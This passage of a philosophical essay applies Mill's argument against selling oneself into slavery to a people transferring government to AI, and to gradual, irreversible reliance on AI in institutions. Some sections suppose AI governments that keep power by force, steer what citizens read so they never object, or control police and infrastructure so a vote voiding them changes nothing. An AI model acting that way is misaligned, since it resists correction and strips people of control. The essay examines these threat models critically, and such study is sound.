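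The debate might be unfair. Lazar points out that AI systems already shape what people believe, and that a small influence on each voter can matter when opinion is evenly divided. If ten million voters are split equally and a system persuades one in a hundred opponents to change sides, the transfer passes by 100,000 votes. Voters who relied on the same systems for information about the proposal might not have given what Mill calls "undeceived" consent.

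Pressure could also come from other countries. A country whose rivals had already transferred power to AI might vote to do the same for fear of falling behind, even if most of its citizens would rather govern themselves. Like most of Virginia's petitioners, they would fully understand the choice but have no good alternative.

These are strong reasons for delay, independent sources of information and more than one vote, but they do not show that every permanent transfer must be involuntary. Like Mill's traveller at the risky bridge, voters might accept the danger, knowing that they cannot verify how an AI system will behave in the future. A soft paternalist could still adopt a conclusive presumption against their consent, as Feinberg suggests for self-sale, though this would not show that these particular voters had misunderstood anything. The presumption would be a fairly small burden on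 a willing country, which could keep renewing AI rule at regular votes.

### How much freedom AI rule would leave

On the freedom-maximizing reading, the transfer should be judged by how free people would be afterward. A reader of the Forethought essay suggests that people might be freer under a benevolent emperor than they are now, because most people already have almost no political power. If AI rule ended poverty and removed pointless restrictions, people might gain many more options than they lost with their vote. In that case, on this reading, a government that blocked the transfer would be reducing freedom.

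But AI rule might go badly. Suppose self-government gives people 100 units of freedom a year, while AI rule has a 90 percent chance of giving them 120 and a 10 percent chance of giving them 10. Suppose also that if people can end AI rule, they will notice when it is going badly and return to self-government in time to keep their 100 units.

| Arrangement | If AI governs well | If AI governs badly | Expected freedom |
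|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Permanent AI rule | 120 | 10 | 109 |
| AI rule that people can end | 120 | 100 | 118 |

Permanent AI rule gives more expected freedom than self-government, but AI rule that people can end gives more than both. The last row assumes that people never dismiss a good AI government by mistake. If they did so half the time, expected freedom under AI rule that they can end would fall to 109, the same as under permanent rule.

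A much smaller chance of failure changes the result. If AI rule had only a one in a thousand chance of going badly, permanence would be the better choice even if people had just a 1 percent chance of dismissing a good government. This is why the guarantees the Forethought author asks for matter so much. Still, people can reverse the mistake of dismissing a good government, but not that of permanently accepting a bad one. So the calculation favours keeping a way out unless voters can be almost certain that AI rule will go well.

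The table also measures freedom only by how much people can do. If freedom means not living under someone else's unchecked power, as Lovett and Pettit think, people lose it on the first day of permanent AI rule, however many options they have. Another of Forethought's readers makes the point by quoting the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, who says that a marsh pheasant has to walk ten steps to find something to eat, but would not choose to live in a cage, even if it were treated like a king there.

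### Whether later generations must honour the vote

A people can vote to stop voting, just as Edward VIII could assent to his own abdication. The self-defeat reading therefore does not rule out the transfer, even though a people would be using its freedom to end its freedom. The purpose of liberty does not clearly rule it out either, since citizens under AI rule might still make most of their own private choices.

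The only claim that remains is that liberty does not require anyone to honour the transfer. Later citizens may therefore demand an election or, if they are content under AI rule, leave the old vote in place.

The enforcement reading gives a more definite answer once people change their minds. If most citizens want to govern themselves again and the AI systems use force to stop them, the systems are harming people who no longer consent. The original vote does not justify using force even against those who took part in it, just as a slave's signature does not entitle his owner to drag him back.

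A nation's change of mind is harder to detect than a single slave's. If 30 percent of citizens want elections and 70 percent prefer AI rule, the 30 percent are in much the same position as any outvoted minority. The transfer seems to lose its claim to obedience when a majority turns against it, but someone has to find out what the majority thinks. The enforcement reading therefore implies that an AI government should hold regular votes on whether it should continue, and accept the results, in which case the transfer is no longer permanent.

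People might also never object because the government had shaped what they wanted. Lazar includes influence over beliefs and desires among the main forms of power. An AI government that selected what everyone read could perhaps keep people content without force. They would be like the slaves made docile by surgery, and the enforcement reading would not protect them. A defender of that reading would have to add that consent counts only if people can hear the case against their government.

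### When a void transfer still takes effect

Mill's remedy for self-sale, treating the contract as void, works because the state is stronger than the buyer. After a transfer of government to AI, the state itself is in the buyer's position. Its courts apply whatever laws the AI systems make, and its police follow the AI systems' orders.

A human autocrat has a similar advantage, but he needs many people's help. If AI systems run the police, the weapons, the banks and the electricity supply, citizens may rightly declare the old vote void, but nothing will change. The systems will be like Feinberg's slave owner behind his high walls, except that no police force will be able to break in.

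On Hart's account, a legal system's basic rule depends on what its officials accept. If all the officials were AI systems, the transfer could remain legally valid even if no human accepted it.

Calling the transfer void might still persuade engineers to stop repairing the data centres, or foreign governments to withhold supplies. It could also restore the people's authority directly if the designers had built the AI systems to give up power when a majority asked, but then the transfer would have been revocable from the start. If the transfer is irrevocable, Mill's remedy comes too late, and a society that wants protection has to arrange it before the vote takes effect.

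### Justifying prevention

A country could give AI systems authority only for fixed terms, as Humboldt proposed for service contracts, and require a new vote to renew it. It could keep the army and the power stations under human control, and forbid building a governing system that people cannot shut down. Its constitution could also ban permanent transfers. Germany's constitution already forbids amendments abolishing the principle that all state authority comes from the people.

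These measures need their own justification. A law that stops engineers from building a system, or a majority from putting it in charge, restrains willing people, which a court does not do when it refuses to enforce a self-sale. Mill accepted in *On Liberty* that governments may take precautions against crime. But he warned that officials can abuse this power more easily than the power to punish, because almost any freedom could help someone commit a crime.

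The liberty principle can justify preventing such a transfer so far as this protects dissenters and children, who did not agree to it. Preventive measures must still do more good than harm, and Mill's warning is a reason to keep them narrow. A ban on AI systems that nobody can remove is easier to defend than a ban on AI advice or on AI administrators whom ministers can dismiss. Under the first ban, a country that likes AI rule could still renew it every ten years indefinitely.

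A constitutional ban on the transfer would bind later generations far less than the transfer itself. The ban removes only one option, and people who regret it can amend the constitution, or adopt a new one if the constitution forbids the amendment, whereas they could not undo the transfer.

It is harder to say what other countries may do. Mill opposed invading Utah to end polygamy, and he would probably have opposed an invasion to stop a nation from choosing AI rulers. A neighbour could appeal to self-defence if it had good reason to expect an attack from those rulers, but the other nation's bad choice would not by itself justify an invasion.

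### A unanimous vote for a benevolent system

Suppose that every adult votes for the transfer and all children approve of it when they grow up, so nobody needs protection from the majority. Suppose also that the AI systems are wise and benevolent, that everyone knows they will remain so, and that nobody ever wants to govern again.

None of the four readings gives a reason to prevent this transfer. The voters know what they are choosing and can expect to be freer than before, and the systems never have to hold anyone by force. Under the self-defeat reading, later citizens would be excused for refusing to honour the vote, but nobody wants to.

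Mill could still object that people who leave all public decisions to others will stop developing some of their abilities. A republican could object that they live under a power they cannot check. How serious the republican objection is depends on why everyone is sure that the systems will behave well. If they are built so that they cannot act against people's interests, their power is not arbitrary and the objection is much weaker. If they could act badly but never will, the citizens are in the position of a slave with a reliably kind master. Either objection would be a good reason to argue against the transfer, but preventing it for the voters' own good would be hard paternalism, which the liberty principle rules out.

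Real voters, even if unanimous, could not have this certainty. They would also have to explain why they wanted the transfer made permanent. If people will always be content with AI rule, they lose almost nothing by keeping the power to end it. If they may one day want to end it, taking that power away means that someone may have to rule them against their will. They might fear dismissing a good government in a brief panic, but they could guard against that by requiring two votes several years apart.

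## Reliance on AI that becomes irreversible without a decision

A society could also lose control of its government without voting to give it up. Suppose a tax office lets an AI system check returns. The system does the work well, so the office stops replacing auditors who retire. Over the next twenty years the courts, the hospitals and the army do much the same. Each change saves money, and few people object. When people want to take some of the decisions back, they find that nobody remembers how to make them.

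The person in Mill's example who sells himself into slavery gives up his liberty in a single act, which a court can refuse to recognise, but reliance on AI can become irreversible without any such act.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. It argues that large institutions serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need human labour and cooperation. A government that relies on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars has a reason to educate them and not to provoke them too far. That reason weakens if AI systems generate the revenue and replace the officials and soldiers. Deliberate steering weakens too, since a strike achieves little against an employer who can replace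 the strikers with software.

Kulveit and colleagues draw part of their evidence from rentier states, whose governments are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can spend its wealth on keeping the elite and the army loyal. They expect a state funded by AI profits to behave similarly. It would also need fewer police and soldiers, who can refuse to carry out a dictator's orders.

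This reliance can develop without a plot by AI systems or anyone else. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that does not, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. People stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary. A state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely for their living on a state that no longer depended on them.

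The comparison with oil states supports only part of this account. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people do not serve in the army and mostly pay less tax than workers, yet politicians court them because they vote. Elections can therefore protect people whose labour the state does not need. It is less certain that elections would protect a whole population in that position, because retired people have working children, and most workers expect to retire one day.

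In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of this kind include only the pressures that worsen the problem and leave out resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have recently bargained for limits on AI. He expects such conflicts to redirect or reverse the process in some places. He also expects countries with different institutions to develop differently, which would make a worldwide loss of control less likely.

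This is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth or inevitable, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters could bargain because studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. People who wait until the loss is obvious may have little bargaining power left.

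### Why a government may be unable to take a task back

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) analyses the problem with principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when someone gives work to an agent they cannot fully supervise. Usually they can dismiss a bad agent and hire another. But a government that has replaced its own experts with AI may no longer have anyone who can judge the system's work or take it over, and it has already spent heavily on the change. The authors call this "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency can hide the growing dependence.

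Returning to human work takes longer when fewer trained people remain. Suppose a tax office needs 100 auditors to manage without AI, and each experienced auditor can train two newcomers in three years. If 50 auditors are left when the office decides to return to human checking, it can have a full staff in three years. If 20 are left, it needs six years, and if five are left, it needs nine. If none are left, it cannot train anyone without outside help. Only the last retirement makes the return impossible without that help, but each earlier one slows the return or brings that point nearer. Until the new auditors are ready, the office has to keep using a system it no longer trusts.

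Wuttke and colleagues also ran an experiment on how people react to this risk. They analysed answers from 1,198 of the 1,201 people they recruited in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, one each on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some descriptions, human officials did the work. In others, an AI system did it, and participants read about either its advantages alone or its advantages and a risk. In the tax description that covered the risk of dependence, the office had laid off so many auditors that nobody could find out why the system was making errors, and the office could hardly go back to human checking.

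Descriptions of the benefits alone raised trust in government by half a point on average, but they also made people feel somewhat less in control. The description of dependence reduced their sense of control much more. On a seven-point scale, the average feeling of lost control was 5.43, compared with 4.14 among people who read about human officials, and the share who scored above the midpoint rose from 45.4 to 81.6 percent. About two-thirds of those who read about dependence or another risk wanted the state to use less AI.

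These figures measure attitudes to hypothetical offices. The researchers told participants that the dependence existed, so the experiment cannot show that using AI in a tax office creates it. It does show that many people who might welcome AI for a task dislike the idea of being unable to take the task back. Their agreement to use AI is therefore poor evidence that they would agree to use it irreversibly.

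Having an official approve everything the system does may not solve the problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that supervisors who receive too many requests may start to approve them without proper checks. An official who has to approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. The paper suggests making approval deliberately harder, so that people have to think about it. It also warns against keeping people in the process merely to take the blame.

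### When dependence becomes permanent disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as a condition in which humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic means of regaining it. People in this condition might still be numerous and prosperous.

The definition excludes mere dependence, temporary delegation and a limited interruption of control. Under it, people need not understand every machine or supervise every decision, provided their institutions let them challenge important decisions and change what the systems are for. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, since they may have a formal right to withdraw it that they cannot use. For example, an organisation may be entitled to switch off a system but have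 no acceptable way to run a hospital without it.

By this standard, the tax office with five auditors is in difficulty but has not permanently lost control, because it could recover in nine years. Even an office with no auditors might borrow some from another country. Anyone who calls a society's loss of control permanent has to explain why every realistic way to recover will remain unavailable, perhaps because essential services would collapse during the change, or because those who benefit from the AI systems could stop anyone from replacing them. Showing that the society has failed to recover by a certain date is not enough.

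This definition is demanding, as it should be, because people often abandon skills and relearn them. But it also means that a society may not know whether its reliance on AI has become irreversible until it tries to reverse it.

### Mill's six steps without a sale

In Mill's third and fourth steps, the seller defeats the purpose of his liberty by giving it up in one act. Nobody does this when reliance on AI grows gradually. The official who introduced the tax system delegated one task, and the voters who approved of it kept their votes. Together their decisions may defeat the purpose of self-government, but no single decision does, and there is no agreement for the law to treat as void. The sixth step doesn't apply either, because nobody is asking for the freedom not to be free.

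The first two steps of Mill's argument still apply to particular choices. If a man lets an AI system manage his savings, society should leave him alone, and his choice is some evidence that the arrangement suits him. But he chooses while other people can still do most other things for themselves, so his choice is not evidence that he wants to live in a society where nobody can, just as driving to work is not evidence that a driver wants a traffic jam.

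Lovett's overworked father also reached his position through a series of reasonable decisions. Inspecting every private use of AI to see whether it adds to some future dependence would be as intrusive as inspecting each new obligation a man like him took on.

The concern in Mill's fifth step still applies, because it does not depend on how someone became unable to leave. If a society cannot take its decisions back from AI systems, its lack of protest is no evidence that it is content. The slave's owner can at least produce a contract, but nobody can show that this society ever agreed to its situation as a whole.

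But the fifth step only removes a reason for thinking that all is well, without identifying anyone whom the law should restrain. On the enforcement reading, the objection is to force, and nobody is using force on a society that has forgotten how to run its tax office. Such a society is more like the woman who gave away a kidney and cannot get it back. If officials or AI systems forcibly stopped people from rebuilding a human administration, that would be wrong on the enforcement reading, just as it would be after a deliberate handover.

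The liberty principle does not prevent a society from acting before its reliance on AI becomes irreversible. In *On Liberty* Mill calls trade "a social act", because anyone who sells to the public affects other people's interests. He thinks it is usually better to leave traders alone, but he accepts that society may in principle control them. A law requiring an electricity company to keep engineers who can run the grid without AI would be a regulation of trade, and legislators could judge it by its costs and results. A ministry that dismisses its last auditors affects every taxpayer, so it cannot claim to be managing only its own affairs. A rule requiring it to keep some auditors, like the law for the electricity company, could therefore be justified without the slavery exception.

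### Unused faculties and officials nobody can replace

Mill has other arguments that fit this case better. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* he says that people's mental and moral powers, like their muscles, are "improved only by being used". He then imagines machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be "a considerable loss" to exchange even the men and women of his own day for these machines, though he considered those people starved specimens of what human beings could become. He objects to having machines instead of developed people, not to every machine that saves someone work.

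Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* applies this chapter to AI systems that recommend what to buy or which medical treatment to choose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends such systems partly on the ground that people can always ignore the advice. The essay replies that deference works like a ratchet. It makes sense to follow good advice, but people who do so get less practice in judging for themselves. The system's advantage over them then grows, which gives them more reason to defer. They gradually lose the judgement they would need to decide when to refuse the advice, even though they remain free to refuse it.

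Cosmos Institute promotes this view of AI, but its evidence is suggestive at best. It cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT did 48 percent better on practice work and 17 percent worse in exams taken without it. Those students were still learning the material. An experienced auditor may lose her skills much more slowly, and people who stop practising one skill often take up another. For growing reliance on AI to do the damage described in the essay, people would have to stop exercising judgement across most of their lives.

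Mill's discussion of bureaucracy, at the end of the fifth chapter, is even closer to the gradual case. He imagines a country whose government runs every business that needs organisation or broad views, and fills its offices with the ablest people. The public would lack the practical experience to criticise or check the officials. A ruler who tried to reform the system would fail too. Mill says the Russian tsar could send any official to Siberia, but could not govern without the officials as a body, and they could defeat a decree by not carrying it out. A more rebellious country might have a revolution, but the new ruler would give orders to the same bureaucracy and "everything goes on much as it did before", because nobody else could do the work. Mill thought that the more efficient such an administration was, the greater the evil would be.

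AI administration would differ from the bureaucracy Mill described in two ways. Mill's bureaucracy took in the country's able people, while AI systems would leave them outside government, without the practice they need. An AI system that obeyed its instructions would also not obstruct a reforming ruler the way the tsar's officials did, but this would remove the protection against bad rulers that Kulveit and colleagues see in officials who can refuse an order. Under either kind of administration, the public would be unable to check the work or take it over.

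Mill's remedy was to expose officials to criticism from equally able people outside the government, who would need enough important work to develop their ability. He admired the Americans because he believed any group of them, left without a government, could improvise one. A modern tax office could follow his advice by having auditors check one return in twenty by hand. That would cost more than leaving everything to the AI system, but it would keep some people able to notice its mistakes and train others.

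These are good reasons for a society to preserve its ability to govern itself, but they do not extend the slavery exception. Mill is explaining what a sensible people would choose, as he does in his case against the good despot, and he says that such questions "do not, in strictness, belong" to the subject of his essay. He also says that a country whose government ran everything would be free only in name, but there he is using "free" in a broader sense than he does in his principle. He gives the state no right to make a competent adult do his own accounts for the good of his mind.

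### Older kinds of dependence

Societies already depend irreversibly on many technologies without being enslaved to them. If the world gave up synthetic fertiliser, billions of people might starve. Nobody voted for this dependence, which grew as one farmer after another bought the product. Jedlička mentions the width of railway tracks as another choice that became hard to reverse. Parliament set a standard width for Britain in 1846, and changing it now would be very expensive, but this doesn't make the British less free.

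People also depend on institutions they could not easily replace. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that the United States Congress could not do the work of federal agencies without completely rebuilding itself, which would undermine its purpose as a representative legislature. The paper adds that relying on other people's expertise is not always a bad idea, and suggests that technical advances may make an AI system's reasons for acting easier to see than a human official's. That would ease some of the difficulties of supervision that Wuttke and colleagues describe.

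Irreversible dependence is not the same as servitude, so the objection is right about that, and Sienicki and Sienicki's definition allows for this difference. But farmers who depend on fertiliser still decide what to grow, and the width of the track does not determine where trains go. Congress cannot do without its agencies, but it can change their powers and cut their budgets. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people in charge of the rest, whereas AI could also take over the decisions about what to do.

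*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) calls reliance "governable dependence" when people can observe it and keep the abilities their roles still require. Many tasks, such as a clerk's long division, can go to machines with little consequence, but people who are supposed to challenge a system or recover from its failure must still be able to do so. If citizens can no longer tell whether AI-run courts treat them fairly, or replace those courts when they do not, they are in much the same position as the Russians Mill described, even if every court adopted AI for a good reason.
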